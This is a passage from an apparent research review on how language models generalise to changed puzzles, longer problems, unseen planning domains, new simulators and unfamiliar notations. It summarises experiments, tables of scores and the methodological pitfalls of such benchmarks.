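All ten models did worse on the 97 easy questions than on the hard ones. The paper's text gives the gaps as 9.1 to 54 points, but the scores in its table imply 13.4 to 61.9. The errors show that the models carried over material from the original puzzles. Human graders found such material in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 easy solutions and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with nearly all of the original solution in 31 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20. A model could also reach the right answer through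 the wrong reasoning. On the easy chameleon question, o1 answered "yes" because it ran through the argument about differences and found no contradiction, and it never mentioned that purple and yellow could pair off.

All nine models that answered both versions did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 percentage points, which shows how much of their trouble came from the familiar wording. They still got between a fifth and a half of the answers wrong with the new stories, so either the models had other weaknesses or some of the questions are less obvious than their writers intended. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new stories and may have worded them more clearly than the originals, which could also have raised the scores. The newest model in the table, o3, had the smallest gap, only three questions out of 64, so testers should measure the gap again for current models before they rely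 on it.

A tester could do the same with planning problems. In Sokoban the player can push a box but not pull it. A domain file that allows pulling and forbids pushing is just as precise as the ordinary one. A classical planner can find which problems are still solvable, and VAL can check the plans without being modified. A model that follows its memory of Sokoban will try to push, and its plans will fail at the first box. Corrêa and colleagues changed only names, so their results do not show how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do on such a test.

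### Lengthening the problem

A model that can apply a rule ten times should in principle be able to apply it forty times. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested this with a small model they trained from scratch, which let them control everything it had seen. They used grid maps with some connections blocked. In pre-training, the model processed random walks over all the maps and so learned which points are neighbours. In fine-tuning, it learned shortest routes of up to about 20 steps on one map only. Each question gave a start and an end point, and the model answered with compass letters such as "E S E E", without any working.

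The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps left out of fine-tuning. It had already been trained on random walks through these maps, but not on their shortest routes. This is a fair test of whether a rule carries over to facts the model already has, but a weaker test than using maps that appeared nowhere in its training.

Longer routes went much worse, with success rates of 0.774 for 21 to 30 steps and 0.530 for 31 to 40. One possible reason is that a longer route has more places to go wrong. To check, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, both short enough to fall within the training range, and tested the halves separately. Let $L$ mean that the model solves the long route and $H$ that it solves both halves when it gets them one at a time. Then

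$$P(L) = P(L \mid H)\,P(H) + P(L, \neg H)$$

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the long route, $P(L)$ | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Solves a single half | 0.920 | 0.893 |
| Solves both halves, $P(H)$ | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Solves the long route, given that it solves both halves, $P(L \mid H)$ | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Solves the long route but not both halves, $P(L, \neg H)$ | 0.082 | 0.061 |

For the longest routes, the success rate is $0.589 \times 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530$. The model solved the halves almost as often as before, but $P(L \mid H)$, its success rate on the whole route when it could solve both halves, fell sharply from 0.811 to 0.589. If $P(L \mid H)$ had stayed at 0.811, the overall success rate would have been about 0.71. Nearly three-quarters of the drop therefore comes from failures to join steps that the model could manage separately.

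Other remedies did little. When the model wrote ten answers and a program kept the shortest valid one, scores rose at every length but still fell in the same way as routes grew. Reinforcement learning never beat the best model that had learned from examples. A small number of slightly longer examples helped more. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding far more routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding routes of 80 steps lowered success. Testers therefore need to know the longest problem in a model's training data before they claim that it has generalised to longer ones, and nobody outside the company knows this for a commercial model.

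The grid model is tiny and does not write out intermediate steps, so its limits do not carry over directly to large reasoning models. GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. Reasoning models still fail as problems grow, at a size that depends on the type of problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they get further on the Tower of Hanoi, where the solution repeats one pattern at every scale, than on many other puzzles. They do moderately well on water-jug puzzles, where each step is simple arithmetic but a small mistake makes every later step wrong. The paper suggests that models can extend a repeating pattern more reliably than they can search. The planning results are consistent with this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Spanner and Childsnack.

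Accuracy also declines on logic problems that don't require the model to write a plan. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four assignments of true and false made a formula true. o1's accuracy fell from 1.00 on formulas with 4 levels of nesting to 0.73 with 8 levels and 0.35 with 12, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The rules of logic were the same at every depth. A model with a small chance of error at each step will fail almost any problem that is long enough, so a low score on long problems does not prove that it misunderstood the rules.

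Lengthening a problem can also make the test invalid. Shojaee and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models fail completely on four puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Malek and colleagues recount that critics then pointed out that some of the problems had no solution and that the study may have ignored limits on how much the models could write. A tester can avoid both faults by using a solver to check that each lengthened problem has a solution and that the solution fits within the model's output limit.

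A test can also require deeper reasoning without making the problem larger. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) generates Sudoku and three similar number puzzles that need a chosen set of solving strategies. Its program starts from a full grid and removes clues one at a time. It accepts a removal only if the puzzle still has one solution and a solver limited to the permitted strategies can still find it. The strategies build on one another. For example, the "naked pair" strategy finds two cells in a row that must hold the same two digits, then uses the basic rule of Sudoku to cross those digits off elsewhere in the row. A tester could explain the basic rule to a model, then give it puzzles that need increasingly advanced strategies. ClassicLogic presents its grids as pictures of handwritten digits, so a test of reasoning alone would need to replace them with text.

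### Changing the planning domain

A new planning domain has new actions, preconditions and goals, so a model has to work from the domain file. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 4,000 examples from each of ten planning domains. Each example contained the domain file, a problem and a valid plan. They tested the model on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, and on 250 problems from each of two domains left out of the fine-tuning, Rover and Briefcase. The prompt contained the full rules in both tests.

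On the familiar domains, 82.9% of the plans were valid, but none of the 500 plans on the new domains were. If the problems are independent, the true rate of valid plans on the new domains is very probably below 0.6%.

Belcamino and colleagues tried three variations to find the cause. In one, they replaced the names with arbitrary symbols that changed from problem to problem. In another, they dropped the step numbers and brackets from the plans without changing the actions. In the third, they trained the model on the shorter format for one round and then used reinforcement learning, with VAL scoring each plan.

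| Training | Ten familiar domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shorter plan format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Shorter format, then reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

The variation in scores within single domains matters as much as the averages. Removing step numbers and brackets cut the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%, although every plan still described the same moves. The model has learned to produce a kind of text and depends on its exact form. The Blocksworld score with standard examples also went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three rounds of training. Each figure comes from one run on 100 problems, so any single score is weak evidence.

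When the model failed on the new domains, it still wrote correct PDDL, gave actions the right types of object and rarely broke a precondition, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It could apparently work out from the prompt which moves were legal but not which were useful.

Frontier models have done better on Rovers, one of these domains, without fine-tuning by the testers. With the rules in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 solved 9 of the 45 problems that Corrêa and colleagues set, and GPT-5 solved 14. The two sets of problems differ, so the figures show only that a language model can plan in this domain from its stated rules, and that it is hard for all the models tested.

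### Changing the notation

The same problem can appear in words, as a graph or as computer code. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, used this to ask whether a procedure that a model learns in one notation carries over to another. Their main task is to find the shortest time for a job when some of its steps can happen at once. One example is mowing a lawn:

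| Step | Time | Must follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the mower out | 5 minutes | nothing |
| 2. Check the petrol | 5 minutes | step 1 |
| 3. Check the parts | 15 minutes | step 1 |
| 4. Start the mower | 5 minutes | steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. Mow | 60 minutes | step 4 |

Steps 2 and 3 can overlap, so only the slower one adds to the total time. The answer is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes, the length of the longest path through the steps. The graph version lists the same steps as numbered points with arrows between them. In the code version, the model is given a program for finding the longest path and has to state its output.

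Lin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families on one notation at a time (graphs, code or words), using four training methods, and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code gave high scores in that notation but did not reliably help with words. Larger models showed the same pattern. A 1.5B model trained on graphs did not apply what it had learned to a problem in words with the same structure, and added up all the times instead. On a question about a fishing trip, it answered 85 minutes instead of 80 because it counted buying a rod and buying bait one after the other rather than at the same time.

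On the lawn problem, a model that had learned from words alone wrote that the solution depended on the "critical path", the technical name for the longest path. It then followed the path through the petrol check without comparing it with the other path, and answered 75. This is close to being able to define a concept but not use it.

Training on graphs and then on words worked much better. The table shows the share of correct answers on 225 test problems written in words, for a 1.5B model trained with 80 steps of reinforcement learning in total.

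| Training | Correct on problems in words |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on words | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on words | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on words, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |

The 78.2% equals the score of GPT-4o without extra training. The order of training and the notation both matter. Training on code and then words did worse than training on words alone, apparently because the model had not learned the task well from code. The benefit was also smaller for OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, which scored 63.1% against 61.3% with the same training, a difference well within chance. That model did improve on the same problems written in African American English, scoring 56.9% against 43.1%.

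Skill in one notation can help with another, but the models here also needed training in the second notation. A good PDDL score does not predict how well a model plans in plain English, so a tester who trains on PDDL to improve planning in plain English has to test that directly.

### Why rules in the prompt and rules learned by fine-tuning give different results

In the planning studies, both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 1.7B model had the rules in their prompts. Gemini planned well with them. The 1.7B model, trained on 40,000 examples, could not plan outside its ten training domains, even though its prompt included the rules of Rover and Briefcase. The models differed in what they had learned to do with the rules.

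Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the example plans become more probable. With ten domains, it looks for

$$\max_\theta \sum_{d=1}^{10} \sum_i \log p_\theta(\text{plan}_{d,i} \mid \mathcal{K}_d,\ x_{d,i})$$

Here $\mathcal{K}_d$ is the domain file and $x_{d,i}$ is a problem from that domain. The sum contains only ten different domain files, each repeated thousands of times. A model can do well by learning one procedure for each domain and using the file only to identify which procedure to apply. A model that worked out its plans from the file could score just as well, but the training does not favour it. The file for a new domain matches none of the ten learned procedures.

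This would explain why arbitrary names did not help. They stop the model from using the word "truck" as a label, but the number of actions and the pattern of their preconditions still identify the domain. It would also explain the legal but aimless moves. Reinforcement learning with VAL rewarded valid plans instead of copies of the examples, but its problems also came from the same ten domains. Belcamino and colleagues mention domain diversity as one possible cause, alongside the model's size and how they represented the plans, but their experiments do not separate these possibilities.

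Training on a wider range of material might teach a model to use the rules it is given. In the grid experiment, Tong and colleagues compared ways of spending a fixed training budget. Training on many different questions with one answer each gave 94% on new maps, while training on fewer questions with 32 answers each gave 82%. The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 school-level maths problems of one kind. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82 when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 0.74 when they gave more practice on fewer combinations. Four thousand examples from each of ten domains provide a lot of practice but little variety. The grid puzzles of Ning and colleagues give more direct evidence that training can teach a model to use stated rules, since their 27B model gained far more from a rule card after reinforcement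 learning on other games.

Frontier models have trained on an enormous variety of rules, from board games to programming languages, and many of them write long working in which they can check each action against the file. The varied training and written working probably explain much of their advantage on planning problems, but size is a serious alternative explanation. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small model. Lampinen and Chaudhry's finding that models generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning supports the first explanation, but not conclusively, because they did not study planning.

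Fine-tuning can still be a good choice when all the problems will come from one known domain. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B wrote too few valid plans for reinforcement learning to get started. Afterwards, it solved at least 90% of new problems in seven of the ten domains, with far less hardware than a frontier model needs.

An experiment could separate the explanations by training two copies of one model on the same number of examples, one copy on ten domains and the other on several hundred computer-generated ones. It would test both copies and the original model on new domains, then retest them on the same problems with one precondition changed in the domain file. A model that plans from the file should change its plan, while one that applies a recipe should repeat the old plan.

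## Testing in household, science and grid-world simulators the model has not met

A planning problem written in PDDL gives the whole starting state, but an agent in a simulated kitchen sees only part of it and learns which commands work partly by trying them. A simulator's rooms, kinds of chore, commands, or notation for describing the scene can therefore be new to a model, but the standard tests change little more than the rooms and the objects.

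### What the official test splits hold back

ALFWorld has 3,553 training chores and 134 standard test chores, which are usually called the "unseen" set. The test chores take place in rooms that do not appear in training, so the agent can't know in advance where the cupboards are. But they belong to the same six types as the training chores, so an agent that has learned to wash a mug and shelve it in one kitchen can repeat the routine in another.

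ScienceWorld has 30 tasks, each with numbered variations. For example, the boiling task may use water in one variation and a different substance in another. The test split contains 1,819 variations that are not in the training split, but all 30 tasks appear in both splits.

Both splits therefore test new instances of familiar kinds of task, and fine-tuning nearly solves the ALFWorld one. Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on transcripts of a scripted program doing chores of all six types. The model completed 94.1% of the test chores, up from 29.9% without fine-tuning. The scripted program itself completes only 89.6%. (The researchers left its failures out of the training examples.)

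### Holding back whole kinds of chore

For a stricter test, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues divided the tasks by type. In ALFWorld, they fine-tuned models on placing one object, cleaning an object and examining one under a lamp, then tested them on heating, cooling and placing two objects. In ScienceWorld, they trained on 17 tasks, such as boiling, using a thermometer and finding animals, and held out 13 others, such as mixing paint, growing plants and testing conductivity. The prompt always listed the simulator's command templates, so models were given the heating command even when they had not been trained on heating tasks.

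The table gives success rates in percent. "With transcripts" means the model had two transcripts of earlier attempts in its prompt during both fine-tuning and testing.

| Model | ALFWorld, familiar types | ALFWorld, new types | ALFWorld, new types, with transcripts | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks, with transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
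| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 90.2 | 24.7 | 7.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M (adapted to long texts) | 98.6 | 23.0 | 91.8 | 43.5 | 14.1 | 29.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B's results depended heavily on which types of chore were in its training. When trained on all six types, it failed about 8 of the 134 test chores, so it must have completed at least about 53 of the 61 that involve heating, cooling or two objects. When those three types were left out of its training, it completed 13 of the 61. It also had half as many training examples that time, but it still completed 86.3% of the chores of familiar types, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The 1.7B model that could not plan outside its ten training domains failed in a similar way, even though its prompt contained the rules it needed.

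The transcripts made the test easier, so the higher scores in those columns do not show that the problem was solved. A program chose the transcripts by comparing task descriptions, and for the new types of chore it drew on the scripted expert's attempts at chores of the same types. The model was therefore following a worked example from another room instead of working out a new kind of chore from a description. Before any fine-tuning, Ministral completed none of the new chores without transcripts, 11.5% with two transcripts of the easier types, and 47.0% with two of the matching types.

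One result is harder to explain as copying. Ministral failed all 61 of the harder chores on a first attempt without transcripts, but the version fine-tuned with transcripts did substantially better on a second attempt when its prompt included those failed attempts. The same treatment lowered its score in ScienceWorld. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the ScienceWorld training material was less varied, so the model had less chance to learn how to use a transcript.

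### Training in one simulator and testing in another

Holding back types of chore leaves the commands and the style of description unchanged. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changed those too, by training a model in one simulator and testing it in four others. They used ALFWorld, BabyAI, a simulated shopping site called WebShop, a question-answering task called SearchQA in which the agent uses a search engine, and a game about crafting items in Minecraft. (The crafting game is called TextCraft, but it is not the strategy game that Artiles and colleagues used.)

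The models were Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, and the training was reinforcement learning. For each task, the model made eight attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward $R_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that task. This is why reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

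Within one simulator, the training carried over well to harder tasks. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. After training on only the easy ALFWorld chores, the model's score on the hard ones rose from 21.4 to 89.7. In the study by Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 21.3% on "hard" chores, but these were types absent from training. Xi and colleagues' hard chores probably included types that also appeared among the easy ones. The training methods differed as well, so the comparison is loose. Claims of "easy-to-hard generalisation" are difficult to interpret without knowing how each study defined hard tasks.

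Training carried over much less between simulators. The table shows the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task and rounded to one decimal place.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | Crafting game | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 |
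| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained between 15 and 65 points in the simulator where it trained and an average of 3.4 points in the others. More than 60% of the gain in the others came from tests in BabyAI, where training in any other simulator raised scores. In ALFWorld, however, models trained in the other four simulators scored an average of 1.4 points lower than the untrained model. Xi and colleagues attribute this to ALFWorld's feedback, which is "Nothing happens" for every invalid command and so gives no guidance to a model that has not trained there.

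The clearest transfer is from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. In the transcript that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant items. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right product. Both tasks depend on good search queries, so the skill learned in one helped in the other.

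After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. The other three scores rose by 1.8 points on average, so the WebShop drop accounts for the average loss of 3.23 points across all four. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent comes to depend on this list and then chooses invalid actions in environments that don't provide one.

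Other figures in the study only partly support this explanation. The fall was probably not an accident of one training run, because it recurred when BabyAI was the second stage of training. A model trained in the crafting game scored 38.30 in WebShop, then 23.00 after further training in BabyAI. A model trained in ALFWorld fell from 34.31 to 25.68 after the same further training. But the 3B model, after the same BabyAI training, improved in WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36 and fell in ALFWorld from 13.19 to 4.50. If a habit of relying on listed actions were the whole explanation, it should have hurt the smaller model in WebShop too. Training in a version of BabyAI without the list could test this.

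Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two simulators one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. It kept most of what it had learned first, losing at most 9.3 points. In the second simulator, it did at least as well as a model trained only there in 5 of the 20 cases and fell short in the other 15, usually by less than 5 points, although Xi and colleagues write that such training "matches or exceeds" training there alone. Developers can therefore make one model good at several simulators by training it in each, but this does not make it good at a simulator it has not been trained in.

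### Boards in an unfamiliar notation

ALFWorld describes its world in English. In many grid games, the description is a block of symbols, as in this Sokoban board, where `P` is the player, `X` a box, `O` the target and `#` a wall:

```
######
#___O#
#____#
###X_#
###P_#
######
```

Five moves solve it: up, up, left, up, right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured how strange such boards are to a model by their perplexity:

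$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i)\right)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the pieces of text in the description and $p(w_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to each piece before reading it. Guessing evenly among the seven symbols that a cell can hold would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban boards and less than 12 on the descriptions in ALFWorld and WebShop. Sokoban is a well-known puzzle that was probably in the model's training data, so the unfamiliar part is mostly the notation.

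Chen and colleagues trained four small models by reinforcement learning on Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They measured Pass@1, which is how often the model's single most probable attempt succeeds, and Pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The table shows both, in percent, before and after training.

| Model | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | FrozenLake, Pass@1 | FrozenLake, Pass@8 |
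|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |

For the 1.5B model in Sokoban, Pass@1 was about a third of Pass@8 before training and three-quarters of it afterwards. The trained model solved fewer boards but solved them more reliably. Chen and colleagues call this "exploration collapse", in which training makes one kind of solution more likely and the model stops trying others. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both scores rose.

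The drop in pass@8 after training is less general than the paper's summary suggests. Pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban it fell clearly for only one and rose for two. In Sudoku, three of the four models never solved a puzzle before training, so their scores had little room to fall. The figures also come from single training runs.

Adding the coordinates of the player, box and target to each Sokoban board raised the 1.5B model's Pass@1 from 25.6% to 52.7% after the same reinforcement learning. Training failed when random numbers replaced the true coordinates, so the gain came from the information in the coordinates rather than the extra text. Since the prompts already stated the rules for pushing boxes, much of this model's difficulty was in reading the board.

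Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a stage before the reinforcement learning. At each step of the game, the model wrote down what it thought the board looked like and what its move would do. The researchers replaced those guesses with the true boards and fine-tuned the model on the corrected transcripts. In effect, the model practised applying the action rules. Pass@1 rose to 59.8% in Sokoban and from 22.1% to 70.9% in FrozenLake.

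Little of this carried over to other games or larger boards. After training on Sokoban, the model did no better in FrozenLake than an untrained one (15.9% against 17.2% on Pass@1, and 49.2% for both on Pass@8). After training on small boards with one box, it solved 0.9% of larger boards with two boxes, compared with 0.1% for the baseline. That success rate is too low to count as useful generalisation, although Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that their agents "can generalize to harder environments".

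### How much of a success belongs to the model

A simulator score depends on both the model and the program around it, which writes the prompt and passes the model's commands to the simulator. Some programs do much more, such as the one in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) for the version of ALFWorld that shows the agent pictures instead of text. The model first explores the rooms while the program records where the relevant objects are. The program turns this record into a planning problem in PDDL, and the model then writes a plan with two kinds of help.

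One is a constraint on what the model can write. Suppose the model has written the start of an action, $u$, while the simulated world is in state $s$. The program sets the probability of the next piece of text, $v$, to

$$p(v \mid s, u) \propto p_\theta(v \mid u) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \text{ followed by } v \text{ begins an action possible in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

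One kind of help limits which words the model can write next. If the agent is next to a closed fridge, the model can follow "open" with "fridge" but not with "table". The other kind is a search that tries many possible plans and uses a formula from classical planning to estimate how far each one is from the goal.

Albinhassan and colleagues then removed each kind of help in turn, using Qwen3.5-27B with the same starting information every time. The figures are success rates in percent. VirtualHome is another household simulator.

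| How the plan was made | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Model alone, with long written reasoning | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| Model with the constraint | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Model with the search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Model with both | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, where plans are short, either the constraint or search was enough on its own. In ALFWorld, where successful plans ran to as many as 30 actions, only the combination worked. The constraint added 16.9 points without search and 66.3 points with it, so subtracting scores cannot show how much each contributed.

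A better test of how much planning the language model does would be to run an ordinary planner on the same PDDL problem without it. The comparison has no such run, although the search already uses formulas from one such planner, Fast Downward. Since the successful plans averaged only eight actions, an ordinary planner would probably solve most of the problems. The model's main contribution would then be finding the objects in the pictures, which is also where most of the remaining failures occurred. The small gap between model sizes when using the program also suggests that the model does little of the planning. Acting directly, the 4B model completed 1.5% of the ALFWorld chores and the 27B model 26.9%. With the program, they completed 90.3% and 95.5%.

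The same caution applies to *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), which reports 99% on ALFWorld for a language-model planner supervised by a symbolic program. *NeSyPr* describes a system that works without this supervision during the test. A symbolic tool makes plans beforehand, and the system turns them into procedures that the model can follow without the tool. Success with this system is closer to success with a concept hint, because the model has to apply the procedure itself.

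*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text-adventure tasks, compared several published prompt styles on a set of cooking games. Qwen3-8B scored 18% with a minimal prompt, 32% with one that listed the command templates and 39% with one that listed the valid actions at every step. Two prompts that included both the templates and rules such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen" scored 28% each. The rules, which are symbolic concepts, brought no visible gain over the templates, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

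Scores also depend on how the test program collects the model's commands. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered in plain text, it often kept writing after its command and invented the game's replies, which it then treated as real. This happened in 478 of 1,100 responses that Cui and colleagues audited, and on matched games the model's score fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues therefore gave most of the recent Claude models a tool for submitting one action at a time. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score should read a few transcripts for faults like this before concluding that the model can't do the task.

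### Where the models of 2026 stand

The suite includes 12 ALFWorld games, 30 ScienceWorld tasks and Jericho's 54 long text adventures. Models get a minimal prompt and at most 100 steps. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure points earned in each game, so they are not success rates except in ALFWorld. The first four rows come from an older leaderboard on the project page, Microsoft's *tale suite*, and the rest come from the paper, which also covers newer models.

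| Player | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho, 100 steps | Jericho, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.7 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.7 | 35.0 | 2.9 | |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 | |
| o3 (medium effort) | 88.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 95.2 | 16.9 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 95.0 | 22.2 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 93.3 | 22.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 20.0 | 57.0 |
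| GPT-6 Astra | | | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Published walkthrough | 100 | 100 | 58.2 | 95.8 |

Strong models now get nearly perfect scores on ALFWorld and come close to that on ScienceWorld, without the testers fine-tuning them on either. ScienceWorld is therefore now as poor a test as ALFWorld of how much a hint helps such models. But the perfect ALFWorld scores cover few cases. If a model's repeated runs at a game always end the same way, 12 successes out of 12 rule out only a true failure rate above about 22%.

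Small models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% on ALFWorld here, but between 26% and 30% in tests by Xi et al. and Palmeira Ferraz et al. With 12 games, chance could explain some of the gap, but the more likely cause is the minimal prompt, which leaves the agent to discover the commands.

Jericho is much harder, but it is a poor test of new worlds because walkthroughs for its games are widely available online. On its first step in *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think older models also knew the walkthroughs but fell into loops after a death or another surprise, while GPT-6 Astra can return to the remembered route. Its score is still about 30 points below the walkthrough's after both 100 and 500 steps. In 21 of the 54 games, it never reached the maximum score, although a walkthrough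 does so within 500 steps. Part of the Jericho score therefore measures how well a model carries out a long plan from memory.

Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) consists of 25 adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s, including *Zork I*. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. The agent has no outside tools and has to learn by trial and error within one long session. Because these games are as famous as those in Jericho, models may likewise remember them from training. Renaming would be difficult in such long stories, so the safest remedy is to write new games and keep them private, as Cui and colleagues propose for their own suite.

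BALROG is the main public suite for BabyAI. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, it has five BabyAI tasks and each model attempts every task 5 to 25 times, for a total of 25 to 125 episodes. At a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error on a model's score would be about 16 points with 25 episodes and 7 with 125, too wide to detect a gain as small as the one from Hu and colleagues' hints. BALROG also describes the valid actions in the prompt at each step, so its scores are not comparable with those from a minimal prompt.

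ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the agent no instructions. The agent sees a grid and has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. A low score could mean that the model failed to discover the rules or that it discovered them but could not use them. To tell which, a tester needs a second run with the rules written in the prompt, like the rule cards of Ning and colleagues.

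## Comparing models of different sizes

Hu and colleagues found that hints helped smaller models more on the six tasks but larger models more in the games. Testing how size affects the benefit of hints requires models that differ as little as possible in other ways. Such models are hard to find because companies releasing a larger model have often also changed the training data, the training method or the amount of reasoning the model writes before it answers.

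### What to hold constant

The clearest comparison uses several sizes from one model family, with the same prompts and the same limit on written working. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of reasoning go wrong, does this with Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 8B and 32B parameters. Each model gets the same prompt templates, three attempts at each logic-grid puzzle, and at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of writing per attempt.

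An equal limit on output length can still favour one size of model. A small model that repeats itself may reach the limit on a puzzle it could have solved, while a larger one finishes early. A tester should report how many answers hit the limit at each size, and repeat the test with a higher limit if many did.

ARBOR's size comparison uses 90 questions per task, balanced between those that the 8B model solved in all, some or none of its attempts. This gives a good mix of difficulty, but it fixes the 8B model's score at about half. The scores can be used to compare the sizes on these questions, but not to estimate what share of the full test each could solve.

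### Size, newer training and longer reasoning

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of the same name, made up of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, to study how accuracy changes with model size and puzzle size. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on this benchmark for two generations of Alibaba's models, and for Qwen3 with and without long written reasoning. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

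| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | no such mode |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.7 | no such mode |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 84.8 |

Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 added 7.7 points. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, a newer model of nearly the same size, added 14.7. Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length added a further 58.1. Comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode would therefore show a gain of almost 73 points with hardly any change in size.

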